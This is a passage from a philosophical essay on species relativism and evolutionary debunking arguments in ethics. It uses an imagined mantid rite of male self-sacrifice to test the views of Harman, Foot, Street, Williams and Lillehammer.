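4. No further moral demand applies to them both and explains, given their different situations, why D applies only to A.

Let A be a mantid male, B a man, and D the demand to give oneself to one's mate. In the provisioning version, the fourth condition fails because a duty to provide for one's young could apply to both and explain the difference. In the version where the mantids value the rite for its own sake, no such shared duty is apparent. A species relativist says that there isn't one, and that the mantid male still has a duty to give himself to his mate.

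Three theories offer some support for the view that the same act could be right for one species and wrong for another. Harman's starts from agreements between people, Philippa Foot's from the way a species lives, and Sharon Street's from what an individual already values. None of these philosophers was defending species relativism as such, but their theories are the best support for it.

### Invaders with no reason to spare humans

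In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended", Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who care nothing for human life or happiness. They have no reason to avoid an action just because it would hurt a human. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that these beings ought not to hurt humans, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. Humans would still fight back and call them terrible enemies to drive off or destroy.

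Harman treats some humans in the same way. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, and whose next job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. The employee would laugh at any moral argument against it. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt, though the police may certainly hunt him as a criminal.

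Harman calls judgments about what someone ought to do, or what it was wrong of someone to do, *inner judgments*. They imply that the person has reasons to act and that the speaker endorses those reasons. Calling someone evil, or an institution unjust, implies neither. Harman notices that "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak, as inner judgments do when the person seems beyond the reach of the motives the speaker is appealing to. He doesn't think the size of the crime explains the weakness, because the same words sound less odd about Stalin if one imagines, as an admirer might, that Stalin dreaded what he was doing and thought the alternative was worse.

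Harman treats the moral "ought" as a relation with four terms, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that D is the act that agent A has the best reasons to do, given A's motivating attitudes M and the considerations C. Speakers rarely mention M, because they usually assume that they share it with the agent and the audience. They can also use an M that they don't share, as when someone says that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek and then says that he himself is going to hit back.

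The host can therefore tell a willing male that he ought to go through with the rite, and the visitor can say that *as a mantid* he ought to, without endorsing the rite. She still can't apply her own "ought" to him unless a shared attitude gives him reason to leave. So Harman's theory leaves humans with less to say about the rite than they might have expected, but it doesn't quite produce one truth for mantids and an opposite truth for humans.

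Harman thinks the shared attitudes are intentions to keep to an implicit agreement, like the one among players in an orchestra, as long as others keep to it too. His main evidence is that most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. For example, they would not let a surgeon cut up one patient to save five others. This would be puzzling if morality grew out of sympathy, since five deaths are worse than one. Bargaining would explain it, because everyone gains from a rule against harming one another, but the rich and strong would gain little from a strong duty to help and so hold out for a weaker one.

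If the rite came from bargaining, it seems odd that males would have agreed to it. Harman, following Hobbes, argues that people can't normally agree to give up defending their own lives, because someone who knows he would try to save himself when the time came can't sincerely intend now not to. Harman allows exceptions in very special circumstances, and most mantid males seem to be in such circumstances, because they say they will stay and then do. But a male who knows he would run has never been a party to that part of the agreement.

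### A wrong act and an agent with no reason to refrain

Suppose the invaders kill a child for fun. Whether the act is wrong and whether the invaders have a reason to refrain are separate questions. Harman distinguishes them in his 1975 paper. He allows that what Hitler did was wrong and that murders by Murder, Incorporated ought not to happen, and denies only that these acts were "wrong *of*" the agents. He also says he is neither asserting nor denying that some moralities are objectively better than others. A realist could accept almost all of this, including the claim that the invaders have no reason to spare the child.

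Harman writes in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* that an act is "never morally right or wrong, period", but only in relation to some moral framework, just as nothing moves except in relation to some background. His argument depends on a link between what morality demands of people and what they have reason to do. In 1978 he had assumed that a moral demand applies to someone only if that person accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance of the facts, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as irrationality or confusion.

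Harman discusses the philosopher William Frankena's answer to this kind of argument, which is that "reason" may be ambiguous. A motivating reason could move the agent, while a justifying reason is a reason to think that the agent ought to do something. The invaders may have a justifying reason without a motivating one. Harman replies that nobody has given evidence of the ambiguity, and that the definition of a justifying reason is circular, because thinking that one ought to do something is already thinking that one has reasons to do it.

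The circle is less damaging than he suggests. A realist can leave reasons undefined and say that some facts just count in favour of an action, including the fact that a child will otherwise die. Harman's assumption also has the awkward result that the less the invaders care about humans, the less they can wrong them. People don't usually treat indifference as an excuse, and the child's parents would think the killers' psychology irrelevant to what was done to their child.

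Harman asked his students to imagine invulnerable Martians who don't care about humans and have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming them. Some students said at once that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Others said it would be wrong, but backed down when Harman reminded them that the Martians had no reason to refrain. A third group continued to say it would be wrong. "I thought you meant no reason of self-interest," one of these students says in Harman's account, adding that the Martians couldn't lack a moral reason.

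He takes the exchange as a test of who is intuitively a relativist, because he thinks only relativists would back down. But a student might back down because the teacher had set the terms of the example. Someone can also agree that duties require reasons without being a relativist. Kant, for example, thought that any rational being, Martians included, has reason to respect others. Harman says in the 1975 paper that he assumes Kant was wrong, so the argument from the invaders works only for people who already doubt that reason alone can motivate anyone.

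The mantids are not much like Harman's invaders. They love their children, keep their promises and dislike cruelty, and a visitor could appeal to any of these. Harman compares two imaginary slave-owning societies. In the first, everyone accepts slavery, but other parts of their shared morality count against it, and a myth that slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. Outsiders can tell these owners that they ought to free their slaves. In the second, nothing in the shared morality counts against slavery, so outsiders can call the society unjust but can't say that the owners are wrong to have slaves. Harman doubts that the second society is likely, since treating people differently because of their birth is arbitrary, and reflective people tend to notice this. A visitor might ask the mantids whether it is any less arbitrary that only males have to die, and they would at least have to answer,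 although by stipulation they have heard the question before.

### What makes a good mantid?

Philippa Foot rejected the idea that morality depends on who accepts it. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, a conversation published by Voorhoeve (2009), she recalls how news of the concentration camps reached Oxford in 1945. The leading moral philosophers of the time thought that moral judgments express attitudes. On their view, she thought, an argument with a Nazi could only be a stand-off between people with different attitudes.

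She eventually found a different basis for moral judgment in the way people talk about plants and animals. Her student Michael Thompson had become interested in the sentence "Humans have 32 teeth." It describes the human form of life, and somebody with 29 teeth falls short of it. It doesn't mean that all or most humans have 32 teeth, since very few do, or merely that some do.

Foot's method, as Voorhoeve sets it out, first describes a species' life cycle of growth, self-maintenance and reproduction, then describes how its members achieve these things. Together, the two descriptions give standards for judging individuals. A peacock needs a bright tail to win a mate, so a dull tail is a defect. The blue tit in Foot's garden has a small patch of blue that, as far as she knows, does nothing for it, so a blue tit without the patch would be odd but not defective. A defect need not harm the animal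 that has it. Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, mentions two of Foot's examples, a honeybee that doesn't dance to show the others where the food is, and a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt with it.

Foot applied the same pattern to human character. A human who can't learn a language or work with others lacks something humans need, and she thought the same was true of someone without courage or honesty. Humans need courage because they often have to do frightening things. When Foot wondered why Thomas Aquinas had listed talkativeness as a vice, a pupil suggested that people who are always talking have no time to think. She repeated this in a lecture, and when a young man objected afterwards that perhaps his girlfriend didn't need to think, Foot replied that everybody does.

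By this method, a willing male looks like a good mantid, at least in the provisioning version before the paste. Rosalind Hursthouse, who developed Foot's approach in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), judges the traits of social animals by how well they serve four ends: the individual's survival, the continuance of the species, its characteristic pleasures and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. The male loses his life and any further pleasures in the rite, but it keeps more of the young alive, and the group depends on males who go through with it. A male who ran would be defective, like the bee that doesn't dance.

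The paste makes this verdict harder to defend. Foot tells Voorhoeve that urban foxes need less speed than country foxes because food is easier to get, so what counts as a defect can change. But that change takes time, and not all surroundings set the standard. A predator without fierceness might be better off in a zoo, but it would still be defective. So in the first years after the chemists' discovery, it would be unclear whether a male who left was defective. After enough generations, the rite would serve none of Hursthouse's ends, except perhaps by holding the group together, and a male who stayed alive to teach his children would probably be the better mantid.

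So natural goodness supports the rite in the version that a duty to one's young would explain anyway. A species relativist needs the version where mantids value the rite for its own sake, and there the theory seems to imply that they are mistaken.

A follower of Foot could try to avoid this result. Levy points out that Foot doesn't identify human good with survival and reproduction, as she does for other animals. If reasoning creatures can live well in other ways too, perhaps the rite is part of living well for a mantid. Even if it is, the life cycle no longer shows this. The claim would rest on the mantids' own convictions about the rite, and Foot turned to the life cycle precisely to have a standard for judging convictions.

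### The wolf that asks why

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), the philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves hunt in packs, and this wolf has always joined in on impulse. Now it can step back from the impulse and ask why it should hunt with the others. It might do better to idle through the hunt and still take a share of the prey.

Nobody can infer from "Humans have 32 teeth" that a particular man has 32, and the wolf can't infer from "Wolves need to cooperate" that it needs to. The wolf can accept everything biologists say about its species and treat this as information about other wolves. In the same way, a male mantid who is thinking of leaving can agree that mantid males give themselves to their mates and still ask whether he should.

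Foot answered that the wolf misunderstands reasoning. It assumes that it can first work out what is rational, in terms of its own advantage, and then ask whether being a good wolf is rational. Foot reversed the order. *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* (2002) quotes her proposal to treat goodness "as setting a necessary condition of practical rationality". For her, a human who sees that a promise matters but gives this no weight reasons badly, just as one who ignores his own future does. On her view, there is no further reason to offer someone who asks for one.

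This is plausible for humans who keep promises. It is harder to accept when, by that standard, somebody should die. The male who refuses after years of thought would be irrational simply because of how his species lives. McDowell wasn't recommending that the wolf cheat. He thought a good upbringing can teach a reasoning creature to see the point of doing its share, but that facts about the species can't replace that understanding.

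The idle wolf may also not be defective at all. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"* summarises the philosopher John Hare's discussion of this question. Biology gives some grounds for doubt, because selection often keeps a minority of cheats in a population. Among some kinds of salmon, most males fight for a place beside a spawning female, while a few stay small and dart in to fertilise eggs when the big ones are busy. Both kinds reproduce successfully, generation after generation. A description of how salmon live would have to include the small males, so it would be hard to call them defective.

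Cruel traits are a worse problem. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to breed again sooner. A male who spares the cubs therefore seems to fall short as a lion. If lions began to reason, Foot's method would apparently make killing cubs a virtue in them. She could answer that a reasoning lion's good would include more than leaving descendants. But she would then have to say which parts of a lion's natural life set the standard and which parts a good lion should overcome, and it is hard to see how she could choose without already assuming that killing cubs is bad. Darwin faced the same problem with infanticide when he judged conduct by the good of the community.

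### Reasons from one's own values

According to Street's Humean constructivism, the wolf has a reason to hunt with the others if it cares about the pack, but it may not have one if it cares only about its own food.

Valuing something can commit a creature to more than it realizes. For Street, part of valuing an end is taking oneself to have reason to do what the end requires. Suppose a male says that his children's survival matters to him above everything, and he knows that only his body can feed them. If he sees no reason at all to give it to them, Street would say he doesn't really value their survival. He can also be wrong about his reasons. If the paste exists and can feed his children instead, a male who cares only about them has no reason to die, even if he hasn't heard of it and is sure that he ought to.

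If the mantids value the rite for its own sake, the paste makes no difference. A male who still ranks the rite above his children, his friends and his enjoyment of life has most reason to stay, while a man with ordinary human values has no reason to do anything similar. Neither is mistaken, and we can explain why without appealing to an agreement or describing a life cycle.

Schwartz and Velasco doubt that Street's theory can establish even simple truths of this sort. Street claims that Ann has reason to buy a calculator, and that this follows from within "the practical point of view". That could mean Ann's own point of view or that of any agent whatsoever, and Schwartz and Velasco argue that the claim follows from neither. Street might try to repair this by adding facts about Ann's situation to Ann's values, but she would still not need a point of view belonging to Ann's species.

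The theory's directness also has a drawback. If a mantid sincerely values collecting the gift from males of every species, and this fits with everything else she values, she has reason to collect it from human males. Street accepts the same conclusion about imaginary people whose values are coherent but repellent. If the mantids captured a man and he told them they were wronging him, he would presumably mean more than that capturing people doesn't follow from his own values. But if he meant that it doesn't follow from theirs, he would be mistaken.

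### Why should the species be the unit?

A relativist has to say which group's standard counts. Kagan's *Relativism* describes relativists as holding that moral codes vary between societies, and perhaps also between groups within a society or between periods. A species could be another such group, but Harman offers little support for choosing it. In his view, a moral standard applies to those who share an agreement, who might be a town, a criminal gang, or an alliance of humans and mantids who have traded for long enough. He thinks a demand that applies to the neighbours of professional killers in America may not apply to the killers, although they are all human. People can also be subject to several moralities at once, as Antigone was when her duty to bury her brother conflicted with her duty to obey the king.

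Harman suggests that what it is rational for people to accept may depend on how their minds work, which may differ from person to person. If all mantid minds worked one way and all human minds worked another, mantids and humans would have different moralities. But the difference would depend on the kind of mind, so a mantid whose mind worked like a human's would come under the human standard despite its species.

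Suppose the 40% of males who reject the rite move across the river with some females who agree with them, and found a town where fathers grow old. On Harman's theory, the duty to die doesn't apply in the new town, and it may never have applied to these males. On Street's, it never applied to any male whose own values didn't support it, wherever he lived. Only the natural goodness theory could imply that the mantids in the new town are defective. But if the town still had healthy children and old fathers after a few thousand years, defenders of that theory would probably have to accept that there were now two ways of being a mantid.

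Natural goodness at least offers a reason for choosing the species, since an animal's life cycle is that of its kind, but it is hard to apply where the boundaries between species are unclear. If a closely related species of mantid has never had the rite, and the two sometimes interbreed, it's unclear what a son of such a pair would owe. A mule, the offspring of a horse and a donkey, hardly ever has young, so one can't easily describe its life cycle by the method that works for peacocks. Species also change gradually, and there was no first generation of mantids that was fully mantid. Foot admits that "there is a certain amount of play" in these judgments. That hardly matters for a bird's tail, but it matters a great deal to a male trying to find out whether he has to die. The rite also applies only to males, so the standard already divides the species in two, and a male might reasonably ask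 why it shouldn't be divided further.

The difference is clearest in the case of a male mantid who grew up in a human family, has human friends, speaks no mantid language and first hears about the rite at twenty. Street would ask what he values, and Harman would ask what he has agreed to. On the natural goodness view, he might owe the gift, or have owed it before the paste, because he is a mantid. Most people will find this the least attractive answer, though it is the only one on which his species matters in its own right.

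For Harman and Street, "right for mantids" can be a useful generalisation about the species, but it doesn't by itself oblige any particular mantid.

### Does relativism require tolerance?

Relativism doesn't imply that people shouldn't interfere with others, though many who encounter it draw that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relativism, a thesis about moral truth, from a position about conduct that people sometimes connect with it. "The rite is right relative to mantids" implies nothing about what humans ought to do. If "humans ought to leave them alone" is true from every standpoint, at least one moral truth isn't relative. If it is true only relative to human morality, it depends on what human morality requires when people are in danger, and under most human moralities, people should help.

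Harman complains that critics include this muddle in their definitions of relativism. They say a relativist thinks that there are no universal moral principles, and also that everybody should follow the principles of their own group, which is itself a universal principle. He thinks relativists can avoid the contradiction by dropping the second claim. But without it, relativism no longer requires anyone to respect the customs of others. If the mantids believe that males of every species owe the gift, then relative to mantid morality they ought to interfere with humans.

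A more modest argument for restraint appeals to doubt. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (published by LibreTexts), David Velleman rests the case for relativism on the observations that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has ever shown one set of norms to be universally valid. Someone who takes the second observation seriously may well hesitate, sensibly, before using force on people who disagree, but a realist who admits that she could be wrong has the same reason to hesitate. Doubt also gives the visitor a reason to hesitate before standing by while a frightened male dies, because that choice relies on a moral judgment too.

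Suppose one mantid town stops relying on shame. A male who no longer believes in the rite hides in the visitor's ship the night before his mating, and his neighbours come to take him back.

Under Harman's theory, the demand doesn't apply to the male, because he knows the facts, has thought the matter through and doesn't accept it. It is wrong of the neighbours to drag him away only if they share some relevant motive with the visitor, such as a dislike of forcing people. If they don't, the visitor can still call it a terrible thing and keep the hatch shut. Harman notes that an agreement can include rules about how to treat people outside it, so human morality may well require her to protect a mantid who never joined the agreement.

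On the theory of natural goodness, the male may be a defective mantid, but a defect doesn't by itself entitle anyone to use force. Foot would presumably call a miser a defective human, yet his neighbours still may not take his money. The visitor has to ask what a kind and just human would do, and it seems clear that such a person wouldn't hand him over. It's less clear that she owes it to *him* to refuse. Thompson (2004), in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, distinguishes doing something wrong from wronging a particular person, and argues that theories which base justice on social practices have trouble explaining duties to outsiders. A theory that based justice on a shared form of life would have similar trouble here, because the visitor and the male don't share one. On such a theory, she might act badly by opening the hatch and yet not wrong him, which is hard to believe when he is begging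 her to keep it closed.

On Street's theory, if their values are as they seem, the male has reason to hide and the visitor has reason to hide him. The neighbours may have equally good reason to break in. It is possible that none of them is mistaken, and the theory does not determine which of them should win.

A willing male is a harder case for the visitor, whichever theory is true. She could save his life only by tying him up. Many humans think that one should stop people from killing themselves, but many also think that well-informed adults may decide that for themselves. So even if only human morality counts, she has to choose between two parts of it. A realist faces the same choice, because she may believe both that the rite is wrong and that it would be wrong to stop it by force.

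### Which side are humans on?

The mantids might likewise look at elderly men dying in hospital, who never gave themselves to a mate to be eaten, and want to save younger men from the same fate.

In popular fiction, a "prime directive" often protects weaker civilisations from interference. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an essay from a group that defends experiments on animals, argues that if humans could think of this rule, a more rational and moral species would surely arrive at it too, and would not experiment on humans. But mantids could easily think of the rule and reject it. Human missionaries didn't regard non-interference as the more advanced policy, and people who believe they can prevent great suffering rarely do.

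In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines aliens of this kind who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. After studying human history, they conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thinks the only question left to ask a human who is wondering whether to help them is "Which side are you on?" He doesn't say that the aliens must be wrong. The question is difficult only if they may have the better argument, but Speaking of Research quotes it and applies it to a malevolent invasion, where hardly anyone would need to think about the answer.

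Williams was answering philosophers such as Peter Singer, who call favouring humans just because they are human *speciesism*, a prejudice like racism. He thought there is no cosmic point of view from which humans either matter or fail to matter, and that it is enough that they matter to one another. According to *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of university teaching notes, he holds that humans as such have a claim on human care that other animals lack. If someone hears that a human is trapped in a burning building, it makes sense to help without knowing anything more about the person.

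A racist could also ask "Which side are you on?" Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu complains that Williams underestimates this likeness to racism, ignores how arbitrary species membership is, and relies on a disputable view of reasons. That view is close to Harman's, that people have reason to do only what could in some way move them. On this view, if the aliens' case for removing humanity can't connect with anything humans care about, humans have no reason to cooperate. But many humans care about reducing anyone's suffering. The aliens' case might well move them, and Williams's view of reasons wouldn't show that those people were confused.

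In *Finding humanity in movie aliens*, Deneen (2002) concedes to Williams that the human prejudice has done some good, for instance by promoting human rights, but suspects it is linked to more harmful prejudices, such as the belief that the universe is a resource for human benefit. A human can side with humans against the aliens and still think the aliens are partly right about the forests.

Williams claims that loyalty to one's own species can be reasonable even if an impartial judge would side with the others. This is easy to confuse with species relativism, which would hold that human survival is right relative to humans and wrong relative to aliens, but a realist could accept Williams's claim too. The mantids could ask one another the same question and side with their own species. But not everyone would answer by siding with their own species. The visitor who keeps her hatch shut is protecting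 a mantid from other mantids, and she would side with him against a human crew member who wanted to hand him over for the sake of good relations.

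## Does the chance that we might have evolved differently undermine our moral beliefs?

The visitor who keeps her hatch shut is sure that a male has no duty to give up his life when there is plenty of food. If she had been born among the mantids, she would probably be outside with the neighbours, just as sure that he does. Darwin's bees gave Cobbe and Joyce a similar worry. Sidgwick couldn't recall a systematic attempt to show that the origins of moral beliefs make them likely to be false. Street (2006) made an attempt of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues that most moral beliefs would probably be false if realism were true, and takes this as a reason to give up realism rather than to conclude that most moral beliefs are false.

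### How selection could shape a value

Street attacks realism about value in general, including about what people have reason to do. On this view, truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes towards them, including desires, approval, judgments and even unreflective feelings that something is called for. A realist can agree that Hitler was depraved partly because of what he valued. But she thinks that, given what he valued, he was depraved no matter what he or anyone else thought of it.

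Street argues that natural selection shaped human values. As evidence, she lists six judgments that people in most times and places have made, then reverses each one.

| Common judgment | Its reversal |
|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, that is a reason to do it. | It is a reason not to do it. |
| If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it. | It is a reason not to do it. |
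| We owe more to our own children than to strangers. | We owe more to strangers. |
| If someone treats me well, I have reason to treat them well. | I have reason to harm them. |
| Altruists deserve admiration and reward. | They deserve dislike and punishment. |
| If someone harms me on purpose, I have reason to shun or punish them. | I have reason to seek them out and reward them. |

The reversals are logically possible, but a creature that lived by them would run off cliffs and attack its own young, so it would leave few descendants. If most people accepted them, that would be strong evidence that selection had not shaped human values much. Street also points to chimpanzees, which seem to feel that they should help a companion who has groomed them or shared food with them.

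Street thinks our ancestors inherited basic evaluative tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that moral judgments themselves aren't inherited. The ability to put such a pull into words and question it came much later. People can reject a pull after thinking about it, but she argues that if the pulls had been very different, people's considered judgments would have been too.

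She gives three examples. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that the situation demanded killing another man's children, and women might not have held it against them. If they had evolved more like bonobos, they might have felt that all sorts of occasions called for sex with all sorts of partners. If they had evolved like social insects, they might have cared overwhelmingly about the community and seen their own survival as good only when it was useful to others.

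The mantids are less strange than any of these. They love their children, return favours and admire altruists, so they accept nearly everything in the left-hand column. They disagree only with the first judgment, and only in the case of a male that has just mated.

The weakest step in this evidence is the move from an instinct to a moral rule. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, examines incest avoidance, Ruse and Wilson's main example. The supposed instinct only makes a person averse to having sex with people they grew up with, while the taboo forbids everyone from having sex with their siblings. Cofnas concludes that the instinct doesn't explain the taboo, and he thinks many other evolutionary explanations of moral norms, including Street's, may face the same difficulty. At best, he says, such explanations show how a belief could have arisen.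 Street grants that her biology is speculative, so she argues only that realists face a serious problem if selection influenced human values about as much as she supposes.

### The two horns of the dilemma

Street thinks a realist who says that selection has no relation to moral truth should expect most human values to be mistaken. She compares this position to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. To illustrate, if evolution had in effect set our answers to twenty independent yes-or-no questions about value by coin toss, the chance of getting at least fifteen right would be about 2%. The example is simplified, since real moral questions aren't independent and many have more than two possible answers.

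The realist may reply that thousands of years of reflection have given humans a way to correct their values. Street agrees that reflection has changed those values a great deal. But people can test a value judgment only against other value judgments and the non-moral facts. If the judgments they started with were mostly wrong, they have been using mistaken judgments to correct other mistaken judgments.

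The other option, which Street calls the tracking account, is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to her that humans might have been selected for responding to reasons, just as cheetahs were selected for speed. She replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and has to compete with others. Her own, the adaptive link account, says that value judgments spread because they made ancestors behave in ways that left more descendants. On this account, the judgment that kindness deserves kindness spread for the same reason as the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

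Street thinks the adaptive link account is a much better explanation. It assumes less, because it doesn't need independent moral truths. It also explains more clearly why the judgments were useful. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, so fires are part of the explanation of why animals notice them. But irreducible moral truths can't physically harm anyone, and parents who believe they should feed their children will raise more of them whether or not the belief is true.

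Finally, her account explains more. Many people are inclined to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This inclination would have benefited groups of relatives and likely helpers, but few realists want to say that it evolved because outsiders really matter less. The adaptive link account also explains why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

A realist could instead say that the ability to see moral truth is a by-product of some other ability, as the ability to do astrophysics is. Street answers that astrophysics extends an everyday ability to work out what is going on in the physical world, which plainly helped people survive. If a basic ability to grasp moral truth also helped them survive, the realist has returned to the tracking account. If it didn't, it is hard to believe that something so specialised arose by accident, just as it would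 be hard to believe this of the human eye. Street's reply is weaker if general reasoning is enough to discover some moral truths, as Peter Singer believes it is for impartial benevolence.

Cofnas raises a possibility that Street doesn't consider. Early humans might have worked out some moral truths by reasoning and punished people who ignored them. People who found the rules easy to follow would then have had more children, and a moral sense that matched the truth could have evolved over many generations. Unlike ordinary natural selection, this process would have had a purpose, because people chose the rules. Cofnas doubts that it happened. The mantids illustrate one difficulty. Females who shun males for running away also influence which males have children, and they would do so whether or not a male really owed his life.

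### Street's way out

Street escapes the dilemma by explaining what is valuable in terms of what creatures value, rather than the reverse. She writes that before life began, "nothing was valuable". Selection, along with much else, then gave creatures their values, and what is valuable depends on which of those values survive scrutiny in light of their other values. So it is no coincidence that broken bones are bad and people think they are.

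For a constructivist, evolution needn't discredit people's values, but mantids who value the rite for its own sake needn't be wrong either. Yudkowsky's theory would also escape the dilemma, but Street doesn't count such theories as realist, because they offer no independent standard by which one species could miss something that another sees.

Critics could object that evolution also shaped the minds that produced Street's antirealism. In a note, she answers by imagining an alien investigator whose values are entirely unlike ours but who reaches the same metaethical view from the same considerations. A mantid philosopher could therefore accept her antirealism without giving up the rite. But Street assumes that the alien shares human standards for what counts as a good reason to believe something, and she suspects that a version of her dilemma applies to those standards too. If it does, the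 alien's agreement gives her view less support.

### A simpler argument from the mantids

The visitor's worry doesn't depend on which evolutionary hypothesis is best. It can be put like this:

1. If humans had evolved as the mantids did, they would believe that a male ought to give himself to his mate even when nobody needs the food.
2. They would have reached this belief by a route as good as the one that led actual humans to reject it.
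3. The two beliefs can't both be true.
4. Someone who knows that two equally good routes lead to incompatible beliefs should doubt the belief she reached by one of them.
5. So humans should doubt that a male owes no such gift.

If ten species had reached ten incompatible views of what a father owes, at most one view could be right, and someone who knew only that she belonged to one of these species would have at best a one in ten chance of holding it. Relativists and constructivists can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the third premise, at least if each view is about what fathers of that species owe. A realist who accepts that premise must reject one of the others.

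Lillehammer distinguishes this contingency challenge from what he calls the inflexibility challenge. A belief is contingent if it could easily have been different while the truth stayed the same, like the reading of a thermometer that depends on which factory made it. A belief is inflexible if it would have stayed the same even if it had been false, like the reading of a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. Neither thermometer is a good guide to the temperature, even if it happens to be right today.

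Much of Street's argument is about the second fault. She argues that humans would have come to value their children whether or not children mattered. She could make this point even if every intelligent species loved its young, because natural selection might have given them all the same value regardless of whether it was correct. She uses the examples of lions and insects to add that human values could have been different, which is the contingency challenge.

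The two challenges therefore affect different beliefs. In the provisioning version, humans and mantids both value the welfare of their young, so comparing them gives no reason to think that this value could easily have been different, though the value may still be inflexible. In the version where the mantids value the rite for its own sake, the comparison suggests that beliefs about what a father owes are contingent.

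In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) thinks that evolution threatens our moral beliefs because of its contingency. He rejects the popular arguments that rely on natural selection's indifference to moral truth, and appeals instead to a species' ancestry. Whales have horizontal tails, while fish have vertical ones, because whales are descended from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down, not because a horizontal tail is better suited to where whales live. Human morality may likewise reflect accidents of ancestry. Selection could explain why humans and mantids both want to feed their young, but whether they admire a father who brings food home or one who is eaten might depend on what their ancestors were like.

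### Do merely possible mantids count?

Mogensen develops his argument through the epistemology of disagreement, which studies how far people should change their minds when others disagree with them. But mantids are imaginary, and it isn't obvious that disagreement with imaginary beings gives anyone a reason to doubt their moral beliefs.

In one way, the chance that we might have evolved differently doesn't seem to undermine our moral beliefs. Suppose the visitor becomes less confident in her moral beliefs after a year of arguing with her host, then learns that the host was a character in a simulation. If the host's arguments troubled her because they were good, they are still just as good. She also wouldn't be entitled to more confidence if a plague had killed every real mantid the night before.

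But merely possible disagreement can't always be a reason for doubt, because disagreement is possible about anything. We can imagine a species that has thought hard about geography and concluded that the Earth is flat. That shouldn't make us doubt the Earth's shape, since we have good reason to think that such a species would have made a mistake somewhere.

Real disagreements between people are evidence about where careful thinking can lead, but imaginary ones aren't, because whoever imagines them decides the outcome. A real species with the mantids' history might have dropped the rite soon after it learned to argue.

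An imaginary disagreement can be more worrying if evolutionary biology shows that a familiar process, starting from slightly different ancestors, would probably have produced it. The evidence about mantises and redbacks gives only weak support for this, because it doesn't show whether solitary animals could ever give rise to a species that discusses ethics. The first premise of the argument is therefore plausible only if "evolved as the mantids did" includes their whole imagined history. Real disagreements between well-informed humans, such as Putnam and Nozick's over welfare, are better evidence that careful people can reach opposite moral conclusions, though they don't show that biology is the cause.

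### Starting from where we are

Lillehammer thinks the mere fact that we could have evolved differently gives us little reason to doubt our moral beliefs. If humans had evolved like bees, they might have failed to grasp much of mathematics, but that is no reason to doubt the mathematics they do grasp. Moral truths could be similar, in which case mantids have missed one that humans know. But a mantid could say the same about humans, and the comparison with mathematics assumes that humans are the ones who got it right.

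But he doesn't think moral knowledge has to rest on self-evident axioms. People can begin with the moral beliefs they have, add what they learn about where those beliefs came from, and see which ones survive. Some won't, but he finds it hard to imagine that this process would lead people to conclude that they may torture their neighbours for fun. Even a sceptic who complains that morally irrelevant influences have shaped our beliefs has to assume something about which influences are morally relevant.

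Lillehammer applies this method to Darwin's bees. If the bees could stop killing their brothers and still have a stable society, humans could reasonably question a practice that causes so much needless suffering. If the hive would die out without the killings, humans might have to withhold judgment and admit that their moral sense gives them little guidance. After the chemists invent the paste, the mantids are more like the bees that could stop. But it would be harder to call the males' suffering needless if they don't think of it that way.

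Street would answer that this still uses contaminated tools to sort contaminated beliefs. Lillehammer denies that anyone has shown all the tools to be contaminated. They disagree about who has the burden of proof. Street thinks a realist needs some reason to believe that evolution left us with mostly sound starting points, while Lillehammer thinks we may rely on each starting point until we find something wrong with it.

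Many people are also more confident that cruelty is wrong than they could be in any philosopher's argument against that belief. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* quotes a debunker's reply that evolution also explains this confidence, including how persuasive the belief feels. The mantids are confident too. But that reply shows only that people can be confident and wrong, which is true of confidence in almost anything.

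### Could one fact explain both the belief and its truth?

Some realists accept that selection didn't favour moral knowledge but deny that true moral beliefs would be a coincidence. They look for a third factor, a fact that explains both why people hold a belief and why it is true.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses pleasure and pain to argue that evolution could have led us to true beliefs about what is good. Animals that enjoyed eating nourishing food, having sex and seeing their children do well pursued these things more eagerly and left more descendants. People then came to judge that the things they enjoyed were good. If pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, those judgments tend to be true, because the pleasure that evolution attached to these activities makes them good. Skarsaune calls this match between judgment and truth a pre-established harmony, a phrase he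 credits to the philosopher David Enoch, whose similar account starts from the assumption that survival is good.

Wielenberg's version concerns rights. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, he takes the third factor to be a set of evolved mental abilities, including reason, that helped our ancestors survive. Many philosophers agree that if there are any rights, creatures with certain mental abilities have them. The same abilities also lead people to believe that they have rights, so if there are rights, it is no accident that the belief is true.

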